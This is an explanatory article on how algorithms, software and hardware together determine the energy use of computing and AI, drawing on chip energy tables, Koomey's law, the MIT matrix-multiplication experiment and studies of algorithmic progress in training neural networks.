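# Software and algorithms as factors in the energy use of computing and AI

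## What decides how much energy a computation uses?

The electricity a computing task uses depends on how much work its software requires and how efficiently the chip does that work. Many computing researchers conclude that engineers designing for energy use should consider algorithms, the design of AI models and the choices of application programmers alongside the hardware.

The argument that saving energy depends on algorithms as well as hardware predates the current AI boom. In *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, a 2014 address to a conference of chip designers, Stanford professor Mark Horowitz named power, rather than the number of transistors, as the main limit on computing performance. He expected further progress to require the participation of application experts. *ISSCC Keynote* (Lipsky, 2014) reported his call for both specialised silicon and better algorithms.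 However, work on power efficiency has focused on hardware for most of its history, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026).

AI has made the importance of software clearer. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) summarises a talk in which William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia estimated that between 2012 and 2024 the efficiency of AI hardware rose 1,250-fold and that of AI software more than 1,000-fold. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) attributes the recent fall in energy per AI task, at least tenfold a year, to both software and hardware.

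### Energy, power and operations

The joule is the basic unit of energy. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a 700-watt chip that runs for ten seconds uses 7,000 joules. Electricity meters and data centre reports use watt-hours, each equal to 3,600 joules. The energy used by a single step inside a chip is measured in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule.

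Energy is average power multiplied by time, so a faster program often uses less energy, but not always. A program that finishes in half the time on a processor drawing three times the power uses 50% more energy. Kowalski, Almgren and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering*, therefore accept runtime as a first approximation to energy only when average power stays about the same.

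An operation is one arithmetic step on numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Computer scientists usually call it a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts. The total number of operations in a task is its compute. Hardware efficiency, or performance per watt, is the number of operations a machine does per joule. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, does about 63 billion operations per joule on the benchmark that ranks the world's fastest machines, or roughly 16 picojoules per operation. Aurora, an American supercomputer, runs at almost exactly the same speed but draws 38.7 megawatts to JUPITER's 15.9, according to Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, so it uses about 2.4 times as much energy for the same arithmetic.

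### What an AI model computes

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on numbers called parameters, of which there may be billions. Training sets the parameters from data. To train a language model, an algorithm has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats these steps over a vast quantity of writing. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer requests. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* that developers train a model only occasionally, whereas inference runs continuously and grows with demand.

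Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, each a short word or part of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and later steps multiply the result by large tables of parameters. Inference begins with prefill, when the model processes all the tokens of the request together. It then moves to decode, when the model produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the whole stack.

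Applying one parameter to one token takes one multiplication and one addition, so a transformer that uses all of its parameters for every token needs about two operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations to produce one token, not counting the extra operations for attention to a long text. Training needs roughly three times as many operations per token, because adjusting the parameters requires a second, heavier pass back through the layers. Published estimates do not always distinguish between the two counts. Vartziotis and colleagues use six operations per parameter per token for inference, the usual figure for training, so estimates of compute can differ threefold even before hardware is considered.

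### Three factors in the energy of a task

A short identity covers any computing task, from a spreadsheet to a chatbot:

**Energy per task = amount of work × energy per unit of work × overhead**

The amount of work is the number of operations plus the number of data moves between the memory and the processor. Energy per unit of work is what the chip uses for each operation and each move. For a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, Vartziotis and colleagues multiply the number of operations by the energy per operation, multiply the number of bits moved by the energy per bit, and add the two products. Their estimate covers only the GPU and its memory. The overhead factor accounts for the electricity used by the rest of the computer, the network and the building's cooling, and for losses in power supplies. It is the total energy behind a task divided by the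 energy that the chip spends on the work itself.

Utilisation is the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work while the machine draws power. A server uses electricity even while it waits for requests, so low utilisation raises the energy used per request. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power distribution add 20 joules to every 100 that the computers use. PUE does not measure utilisation, because energy that reaches idle servers counts the same as energy that reaches busy ones. A building full of idle machines can therefore have an excellent PUE. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki call PUE the standard measure for a facility but no longer a sufficient one by itself.

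Different people control the three factors. Algorithm designers and programmers largely decide the amount of work. Their influence comes partly from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed result, and partly from application-level efficiency, meaning the energy a program saves through how it uses its methods and machines. Application-level efficiency depends on which model the program calls, how often, with how much input and at what numerical precision. Chip designers decide most of the energy per unit of work, and the operators of servers and data centres decide most of the overhead.

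Kowalski and colleagues divide the factors similarly for scientific simulation. In their account, hardware determines the energy used by each elementary operation, algorithms determine the computation a given task needs, and models determine the computation needed for a useful scientific insight. An aircraft designer, for example, can save energy without better chips or algorithms by screening many wing shapes with simplified physics and keeping the compute-intensive simulation for the final check.

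Because the factors multiply, improvements to different factors compound. In a hypothetical example, a request needs 100 trillion operations, the chip uses one picojoule for each (including data movement), and overhead doubles the total. The chip uses 100 joules and the whole task uses 200. An algorithm that needs half as many operations cuts the total to 100 joules. Also switching to a chip that is twice as efficient cuts it to 50 joules, a quarter of the original.

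That result assumes that the overhead shrinks in proportion to the work, which it may not do. Suppose the original 100 joules of overhead came from a server that stays switched on all the time, and no further requests arrive to fill the time the two improvements freed. The chip now uses 25 joules per request but the server still uses 100, so the total is 125 joules rather than 50, and half of the expected saving is lost. The operator can recover that half by putting four times as many requests on the same server. A programmer can also lose the whole saving without changing the hardware. If the application starts to send requests that need four times as many operations, each one uses 200 joules again, even on a full server.

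### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Operations are the easiest part of the work to count, but a chip often uses more energy fetching numbers than calculating with them. Horowitz's talk made this widely known with a table of energy figures for 45-nanometre chips. (The number of nanometres identifies a generation of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer.) The figures are out of date, but engineers still cite them for their proportions. *From Picojoules to Gigawatt-hours* (Fröning, Barley and Gausepohl, 2026) presents them alongside an update for 7-nanometre chips that Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google published in 2021.

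| Step | 45 nm, 2014 (picojoules) | 7 nm, 2021 (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Read 64 bits from a small memory on the chip (8 kB) | 10 | 7.5 |
| Read 64 bits from a larger memory on the chip (1 MB) | 100 | 14 |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary main memory | 1,300–2,600 | about 1,300 |
| Read 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory | not listed | 250–450 |

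In 2014, reading 64 bits from main memory used as much energy as at least 350 multiplications or 1,400 additions of 32-bit numbers. Per 32 bits read, that is at least 175 multiplications or 700 additions. The gap is wider for smaller numbers, because the energy used by arithmetic falls faster than the energy used by fetching. In *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016), which also covers 45-nanometre chips, a read from main memory uses over 3,500 times as much energy as adding two 16-bit whole numbers.

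Moving data takes more energy the farther it travels. To send a bit, a circuit has to charge or discharge a wire, which takes ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage swing and C is the wire's capacitance, its ability to hold charge. Capacitance grows in proportion to the wire's length. Lee and Bruck (2026) explain in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* that long connections also need repeaters and drivers to keep the signal readable, so energy can rise faster than distance. They estimate that main memory sits about a centimetre from the processor, roughly ten thousand times the shortest feasible distance on a chip. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory mounted right beside the processor, partly to reduce the energy used to move data.

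Newer values keep the same proportions. For Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.70 picojoules for a 16-bit operation in the chip's matrix units and about 105 picojoules for each byte read from high-bandwidth memory. Reading one 16-bit number therefore takes about as much energy as 300 operations. For the later H100, Vartziotis and colleagues use 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 per bit read, which puts the ratio at about 360.

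Published figures for memory energy vary, mostly because they count different parts of the path between memory and processor. A stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, draws 40 watts while delivering 1,638 gigabytes a second, according to an approximate comparison in Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). That is about 3 picojoules per bit for the memory alone. *LLMET* (2026) gives 5.7 to 6.6 picojoules per bit for recent generations, including the input and output circuits. Karfakis and colleagues get 13.1 picojoules per bit on the A100 because they also count 8.5 picojoules of overhead on the GPU. An estimate of AI energy that uses the memory maker's figure will be too low.

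The share of energy that goes to fetching data depends on how often the chip reuses what it fetches. During decode for a single user, the A100 uses about 210 picojoules to read a 16-bit parameter, then 1.4 picojoules to do two operations with it. If it serves 150 users in the same pass, each read supports 300 operations, which together use about as much energy as the read. Prefill and training reuse each parameter across many tokens, and Ma and Patterson accordingly describe prefill as usually limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory.

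The distinction helps explain an apparent disagreement at the National Academies workshop. Vivienne Sze of MIT said that data movement dominates the energy use of AI, while Dally said that computation now uses most of the energy. Dally was asked about training on clusters of closely packed chips, where communication now uses little energy. Sze's statement fits the decode phase best, especially when a server handles few requests at a time.

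### How far software reaches into the other factors

Energy per unit of work, which the identity assigns to the chip designer, also depends on the computation being run. Fröning and colleagues ran single transformer layers, with the dimensions of ten different language models, on one type of Nvidia GPU and measured between 1.3 and 10.3 picojoules per operation. Layers from small models used the most energy per operation, because the energy for fetching and scheduling, and the power the chip draws regardless of load, were spread over too little arithmetic.

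The chip's clock speed also affected energy use. At a low speed the work takes longer, so the constant power draw adds up, but a higher speed needs a higher voltage, and energy rises with the square of the voltage. An intermediate speed used the least energy, and which speed that was depended on the model and the length of the text. Using it instead of the fastest speed typically saved 10 to 20 per cent of the energy and slowed the work by about the same percentage.

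Some wasted energy does not show up in running time. Karfakis and colleagues measured AI jobs on A100 GPUs whose runtimes were within 10 per cent of one another and found up to 6.6-fold differences in energy per GPU. One cause is padding. The matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, so when a server handles only a few requests at once, the software fills the empty places with zeros. In decode runs with very small batches, the chip did up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the answer needed, but this did not show up in the runtime because the chip was waiting for memory anyway.

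The same team used its energy model to estimate how much energy better hardware would save. They simulated a cluster of A100 chips training one large model and running another, and doubled the cluster's memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed, one at a time. With the software settings unchanged, no upgrade saved more than 6 per cent of the energy per token, because the extra memory went unused and faster parts only shortened the time during which the chips drew their constant power. When the researchers also changed software settings, such as how many requests the chips handle together and how the model is divided among them, the same upgrades saved up to 31 per cent. These results are simulated, but the energy model's predictions for real A100 runs were within about 7 per cent of the measured energy on average.

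## Why are better chips not enough on their own?

For about three decades, each new generation of chips ran existing programs faster and used less electricity per calculation, with little work from programmers. That easy gain ended in the early 2000s. Chips still improve, but more slowly, and users get the full benefit only after they replace their machines and adapt their software.

### How smaller transistors used to save energy

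A transistor is an electrical switch, and a modern processor contains billions of them. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The energy savings came from a related pattern called Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974.

Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly proportional to CV², where C is its capacitance and V the supply voltage. Dennard scaling holds when engineers shrink the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. Suppose both fall by 30 per cent. C drops to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, so each switch uses about a third as much energy. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, so its power roughly halves. Its area also roughly halves. A chip of the same size then holds twice as many transistors and runs them 40 per cent faster,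 but draws no more power.

The saving depends heavily on the voltage:

| After dimensions shrink by 30 per cent and speed rises by 40 per cent | Voltage also falls by 30 per cent | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.34 of the old value | 0.70 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Designers could not keep lowering the voltage indefinitely. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, so a chip with a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By about 2005, leakage had cancelled most of the benefit of lowering the voltage. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) write in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient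 AI systems* that voltage has effectively stopped falling. Energy per switch still drops with each generation, but only because capacitance is still falling.

Chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds every year without overheating the chip, so they put several processors, called cores, on each chip instead. A program written for one core gains nothing from the others until a programmer divides its work among them. A chip also cannot always run all its transistors at once. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay off, and in 2011 several research groups projected that it could reach 50 to 80 per cent of a chip within a few generations.

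### Koomey's law and its slowing

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues measured the combined effect of these changes on whole computers. They found in 2011 that the number of calculations a computer could do per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Koomey later reported in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the same data showed a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. The first rate multiplies efficiency about 76-fold in a decade and the second about 14-fold. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to about 2000.

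These figures describe computers running at full output, which most computers rarely do. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD found that between 2008 and 2016, efficiency in typical use, when a machine is mostly idle or on standby, improved faster than efficiency at peak output. Chip designers can therefore still save a lot of energy on a laptop by cutting the power it uses when idle. AI servers benefit less from such savings because operators try to keep them busy.

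Supercomputers show a similar slowdown. In *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) compared high-performance computers from 2008 to 2023 and found that the best energy efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. If both trends applied to the same machine, its power draw would double about once a decade. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient supercomputer did 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, a doubling roughly every two and a half years. Efficiency improved faster for a few years after 2019 as GPUs spread through the rankings, but the most recent rankings showed little improvement.

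Today's circuits also have a practical minimum energy per operation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the energy of one operation from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules now, and puts the practical limit of current chip technology at around 0.1 picojoules. Mamaluy and colleagues reach a similar figure by starting from the energy of a single transistor. An advanced transistor uses only 30 to 50 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule) per switch, but multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes thousands of switches and the wiring between them, which brings the energy to between 0.1 and 5 picojoules. The arithmetic units of Nvidia's H100 use about half a picojoule per 16-bit operation, which is already within about a factor of ten of the limit. More efficient arithmetic would also not reduce the energy used to fetch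 data, which is larger.

### AI chips improve faster than the installed machines

AI chips have nevertheless kept improving. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), by Spencer and Singh of the International Energy Agency, estimates that leading AI processors have gained 30 to 40 per cent in performance per watt each year over the past decade. The estimate is based on Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs and Google's tensor processing units, which are chips designed for neural networks. At that pace, efficiency doubles every two to two and a half years, close to Koomey's slower, post-2000 rate, and rises 14-fold to 29-fold in ten years. The gains have been uneven and are gradually shrinking as transistor technology matures.

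A better chip saves no energy until someone installs it. If a company replaces the oldest fifth of its machines every year, the new chips are 35 per cent more efficient each time, and all the machines do equal work, the average operation uses about twice as much energy as it would on the newest chips. A software update that halves the number of operations can reach all five generations within days. At a company expanding so quickly that each year's purchases do twice as much work as the previous year's, the average operation uses only about 37 per cent more energy than on the newest chips. AI companies are closer to this case, so slow replacement matters less for them than for most owners of computers.

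Limited supply slows the process further. Spencer and Singh expect a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to last until at least late 2027, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. Buildings change more slowly than chips. Moving from a PUE of 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total energy use by a quarter, but designers largely fix a data centre's PUE when they choose its cooling system and site. The less efficient buildings will take years to replace. Spencer and Singh conclude that, for these reasons, hardware gains usually take longer than software gains to affect total energy use.

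Software can also delay the benefits of new chips. At the National Academies workshop in November 2024, Dally said that a new GPU generally takes one to two years to make an impact, depending on how long testing and software adaptation take. He advised owners who care about energy to retire old hardware, and argued that making a GPU accounts for a small part of its lifetime emissions. Sze replied that manufacturing also matters, since a highly specialised chip may have a short life if it cannot run newer models.

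### Why some gains belong to both sides

Dally estimates that hardware efficiency rose 1,250-fold from 2012 to 2024 and software efficiency more than 1,000-fold, which suggests that the two have contributed about equally. He speaks for Nvidia, which sells the hardware, and the published summary of his talk does not explain how he calculated either figure. He also estimates that the inference performance of a single chip rose 5,000-fold. That is four times the gain in hardware efficiency, so the 2024 chip draws about four times as much power as the 2012 one.

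The 1,250-fold hardware gain is much larger than the IEA's annual rate would produce. Growth of 30 to 40 per cent a year for 12 years would give a 23-fold to 57-fold improvement, while a 1,250-fold gain needs about 81 per cent a year. The extra years at the start of Dally's period may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from what each estimate counts as an operation. Dally said the main source of Nvidia's gains was using fewer bits per number, as few as 4 instead of 32, rather than smaller transistors. A chip that does many small operations in place of one large one scores much better if each counts as one operation.

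Using fewer bits saves energy on storage, data movement and arithmetic. A 4-bit number has an eighth as many bits to store and move as a 32-bit one. The energy for arithmetic falls even faster, because a circuit that multiplies whole numbers works much like long multiplication, with one row for each digit. Halving the number of digits halves both the number of rows and the length of each row, so the circuit needs about a quarter as many parts.

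The full energy saving from 4-bit arithmetic depends on both the chip and the model. The chip maker has to build arithmetic units that accept 4-bit numbers, and the people who prepare the model have to keep its answers accurate after rounding. Each 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so they need to choose those values carefully and sometimes train the model further to recover lost accuracy. If they leave the model at 16 bits, the 4-bit units go unused. If they convert the model but run it on a chip without 4-bit units, the software has to expand each number before using it, which limits the saving to memory and data movement.

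For this reason, experts classify the same gain differently. Dally credits number representation to the chips. Spencer and Singh list quantised inference, which uses fewer bits per number than training, among software improvements. Sze described reduced precision as joint design of models and hardware, which will often need hardware support and has to be weighed against accuracy. Sparsity, which means having many zeros in a model so that the chip can skip them, is also hard to classify, and Dally mentioned it in connection with both chips and software. Multiplying 1,250 by 1,000 to get a combined gain of more than a million is therefore risky, because some savings may be counted in both numbers.

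### A matrix multiplication made 60,000 times faster

The effects of hardware and software are easier to separate in ordinary programs, because a programmer can change the code without changing the machine. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues did this in *There's plenty of room at the top* (*Science*, 2020). The "top" is software, algorithms and processor architecture, while the "bottom" is the physics and manufacture of transistors. Their main example is multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, which is also the main calculation in AI.

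One program began as four lines of Python, a language popular because it is easy to write. Translating it into C, a language closer to the machine, made it 47 times faster. The final version, tuned in detail for the processor, was 62,806 times faster than the Python, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*, a series of blog posts on sustainable computing.

MIT teaches the same experiment to its students, using matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and its results differ slightly from those in *Science*. The last row of figures below comes from FastCode's *mxm demo* (2024). The rest come from *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* by Schardl (2023), who also co-wrote the *Science* paper.

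| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Speed compared with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C with the loops in a better order | 178 | 118 |
| The same, with compiler optimisation | 55 | 385 |
| C using all cores, the cache and vector instructions | 0.39 | 53,292 |

Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, reads each instruction while the calculation runs and works out what kind of data it applies to. Python also uses more memory, storing a whole number in 24 bytes rather than 4, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today. A C compiler translates a program into machine instructions before it runs, so the processor can skip most of this work.

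Reordering the loops changes only the order in which the program reads the numbers. C stores a matrix row by row, and the processor fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers. The original order ran down the columns of one matrix, so the program used one number from each block and then jumped 32,768 bytes ahead. The new order ran along the rows, so the program used all eight. This made the program 6.5 times faster. Turning on the compiler's automatic optimisation then more than tripled the speed.

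The last row of the table combines several changes that together gave another 140-fold improvement. The machine had 18 cores, so dividing the work among them accounts for a factor of about 18 at most. The remaining factor of about eight came from splitting the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fast memory and from using vector instructions, each of which does the same operation on several numbers at once.

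All six versions do the same 137 billion multiplications and additions, so an estimate based on the number of operations would give the same energy for the Python program that took almost six hours and the C program that took less than half a second. The waste came from running the interpreter's own instructions, fetching data and leaving most of the machine idle. According to course notes at UC Riverside, the machine's peak speed was 836 billion operations per second. The Python version reached less than a thousandth of one per cent of that speed, and the final version about 42 per cent.

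The experiment measured time, not energy. The tuned program keeps 18 cores busy, so the machine draws more power while it runs. Even if it drew ten times as much, the energy for the calculation would still fall more than 5,000-fold. The difference between saving time and saving energy matters more for single steps. If spreading the work over 18 cores makes the program 18 times faster but triples the power, energy use falls only sixfold.

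Few programmers could save this much in practice, because Python programs that multiply large matrices normally call a library that experts have already tuned, as does AI software. The experiment is better evidence about the large body of code that nobody has tuned. *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's law*, an IEEE Spectrum article by three of the same researchers, explains how such waste accumulates. For decades faster chips arrived every year, so programmers saved their own time by adapting general tools to narrow jobs. To recognise a spoken "yes" or "no", for example, a developer might use a program that recognises thousands of words. If each such shortcut is 80 per cent as efficient as purpose-built code, a program with 20 layers of them is about 1 per cent as efficient as it could be.

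### How fast have algorithms improved?

Replacing a method with a new algorithm can cut the number of steps by far more than tuning the existing method for a given machine. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) describes how Neil Thompson and Yash Sherry of MIT measured how often this happens. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers to trace 113 "algorithm families", each a set of methods for the same problem, from the 1940s onwards. An average family contained eight algorithms, of which only a couple improved on earlier ones.

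Thompson and Sherry compared algorithms by their worst-case complexity, which is how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem when the data are as unfavourable as possible. A simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. Better methods take about n times the logarithm of n. The advantage of a better algorithm grows with the amount of data, from about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items to about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

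For large problems, 43 per cent of the algorithm families improved from year to year at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's law. In 14 per cent, algorithms far outpaced hardware. The biggest gains came where researchers replaced an exponential algorithm, whose work multiplies with each item added, with one whose work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Faster hardware cannot make up for this difference. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. To find the shortest route between 1,000 popular places on a map, according to Thompson, an old method could easily take a million times as much computation as a modern one.

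Of the algorithm families, 57 per cent improved more slowly than hardware. The gains also came in large, infrequent steps, so a company cannot plan on a better algorithm next year as it once could on a better chip. The study counted the steps each algorithm needs in theory, without running the algorithms or measuring their time or energy use. A method that needs fewer steps may read memory in a pattern that makes each step take more time or energy.

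An older comparison, based on running times, appeared in a report by advisers to the White House. Over 15 years, the time needed to solve a benchmark production-planning problem fell from 82 years to a minute, a 43-million-fold speedup. The problem was a linear program, in which the goal is to find the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest production schedule that meets all orders. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, according to a passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias.

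That example is unusually favourable to software. The same blog post quotes other studies of linear programs that attribute the gains over about 20 years equally to algorithms and hardware, and researchers attribute about half of the progress in computer chess to each. For systems of equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, hardware brought a 10,000-fold gain over 25 years and software a millionfold gain. Some physics simulations in the collection owe about half their speed-up to hardware and half to software, but researchers chose them afterwards because they showed software gains, so they may overstate software's contribution.

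### Improvements that exist only on paper

Some better algorithms save no energy. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams presented a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Many computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower that exponent by any fixed amount, and they used the assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. The paper refutes the assumption by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992.

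This is a major theoretical result, but it would save little energy. It reduces the work by a factor of n to the power 0.0008, where n is the length of the list. That is about 2 per cent for a list of a trillion numbers, and the work halves only when the list reaches 2^1250 numbers, a figure with 377 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. This calculation also ignores constant factors, the fixed amount of extra work that a complicated method does for each step of the formula, which would probably make the new method much slower than the old one on any real list.

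The 3SUM result is an extreme case of a common problem. Complexity formulas show which method is better when the data are large enough, but not whether anyone's data are that large. Mytton also questions how many published algorithms ever reach the software that most programmers write. Search engines and route planners depend on such algorithms, but a company's payroll system may spend most of its time waiting for a database.

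According to an IEEE Spectrum article, speed-ups from tuning existing code may be "sporadic, uneven, and unpredictable", and a company may not know what it has gained until it has paid for the programmers' time. Few programmers are trained to write parallel code. Companies that run the same program on a huge number of machines, as Google and Amazon do, are the most likely to recover the cost, because a 1 per cent saving then amounts to a lot of electricity.

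### Did better chips make the better algorithms possible?

Some apparent progress in software may itself depend on hardware. A post on Overcoming Bias notes that chips and algorithms seem to have improved at similar rates, even though huge companies develop chips and scattered researchers develop algorithms. The author favors the explanation that gains in hardware drive the gains in algorithms. Researchers may have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but be able to test them only when computers are fast enough. Or they may already know methods that need a lot of memory or preparation and pay off only on larger machines. The author concludes that governments should fund hardware research before algorithm research, since the algorithms will follow anyway.

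The history of AI fits this explanation. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks in the 1980s, but it became dominant only after 2012, when they could run it on GPUs with large data sets. Transformers succeeded partly because they can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units but would have brought little benefit on a single-core processor.

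Hardware explains progress in ordinary algorithms less well. Replacing an exponential-time method with a much faster one usually takes a mathematical idea rather than a bigger computer, and the new method also runs faster on old machines. If hardware were the main driver, the 113 algorithm families would probably have improved at more similar rates, although some may have had less room left to improve. The MIT matrix experiment used the same machine throughout, so its gains did not come from new hardware. The first 385-fold speedup came from a change of language, a better loop order and compiler optimisation. Only the remaining 140-fold speedup relied partly on multiple cores and vector instructions, which older chips did not have.

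Mamaluy and colleagues argue that dramatic savings in AI require new kinds of chip, some of which would multiply numbers with a few movements of electric charge instead of thousands of switches. They aim for 0.001 to 0.1 picojoules per operation, 100 to 10,000 times less than whole computers use today. A US Department of Energy roadmap aims to improve the energy efficiency of microelectronics 100-fold within a decade. That would require gains of about 58 per cent a year, compared with the 30 to 40 per cent that AI processors have achieved. New kinds of chip could lower the minimum energy a circuit needs, which software cannot do. But Mamaluy and colleagues also want engineers to design the materials, circuits and computer architecture together, and they note that existing chips modelled on the brain get their practical savings from architecture and algorithms.

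Computing researchers often call software and hardware complements, a word with two meanings. In the identity for energy per task, software and hardware are interchangeable, so a company with a fixed budget can choose whichever saving is cheaper. Economists use "complement" in a stronger sense, for things that are worth more together than apart. Low-precision circuits and models converted to use them are complements in this sense, because each saves much less energy alone. So are software settings and the memory upgrades that Karfakis and colleagues simulated on A100 GPUs, because the upgrades did little until the settings changed too.

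Future gains in AI chips may depend increasingly on changes to the models that run on them. Dally told the National Academies workshop that designers have largely used up the savings from number representation and complex instructions, and that he expects the next ones to come from sparsity, which lets a GPU skip calculations involving zeros. Model developers have to produce those zeros without losing accuracy, and in places where the circuits can detect them with little overhead. Dally said chip designers still need more research to build GPUs that use the zeros well.

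## How much less compute does it now take to train a model to a given level?

By 2019, researchers could train an image classifier to match the best system of 2012 with one forty-fourth of the compute. For language models, most estimates are that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, and one estimate is a factor of 60. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure slightly different things, and partly because AI companies publish few figures on the compute they use.

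### How researchers measure the saving

Thompson and Sherry could compare ordinary algorithms by the number of steps each needs in theory. Neural networks give approximate answers, and there is no formula for how much training a given accuracy requires. Researchers therefore pick a level of performance that an earlier model reached and look for the least compute any later model needed to match it.

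Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this approach to AI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They preferred it to the usual list of record scores because a record can come from a bigger budget as easily as from a better method. Scores are also hard to compare. Raising accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent is far more impressive than raising it from 89 to 94, although both are gains of five points.

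Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If a model needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score when trained the old way and 25 when trained the new way, the gain is 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number, because some methods save far more in large training runs than in small ones.

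*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) applies the same measure to improvements that developers add to a finished model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. A researcher measures the model's score with and without the improvement, then estimates how much training compute the model would have needed to reach the higher score without it. Dividing that estimate by the compute used to train the model gives the gain. If the improved model beats a bigger model that lacks the improvement, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the gain.

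To compare gains over different periods, researchers convert them into a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to fall by half:

**Halving time = period × log 2 ÷ log (total gain)**

A 44-fold gain over seven years is about five and a half halvings of compute, or one every 15 months or so. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1.7 each year. This conversion assumes steady progress, but gains usually arrive in jumps.

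### A 44-fold saving in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet as their standard. The success of this neural network in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in the field. It sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories. In the version they trained, the correct label was among its five best guesses 79.1 per cent of the time.

EfficientNet, a Google image model from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. Over the seven years between the two models, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. The comparison used freely available versions of later image models, most of which were trained until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. The compute for each model is the number of operations per image multiplied by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it.

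Some of the saving came from needing fewer passes through the training images, and some from doing fewer operations in each pass. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so total compute fell by a factor of 4.3. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, each with half as many operations.

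The exact figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet's training ran for 90 passes, but the network was already within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the later models adjusted their parameters during training, which often made those models look two to four times more efficient. Other choices pushed the figure down. Their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original, and they did little to tune the later models to reach a low target quickly. They also left out gains from using fewer bits per number and from keeping GPUs busier.

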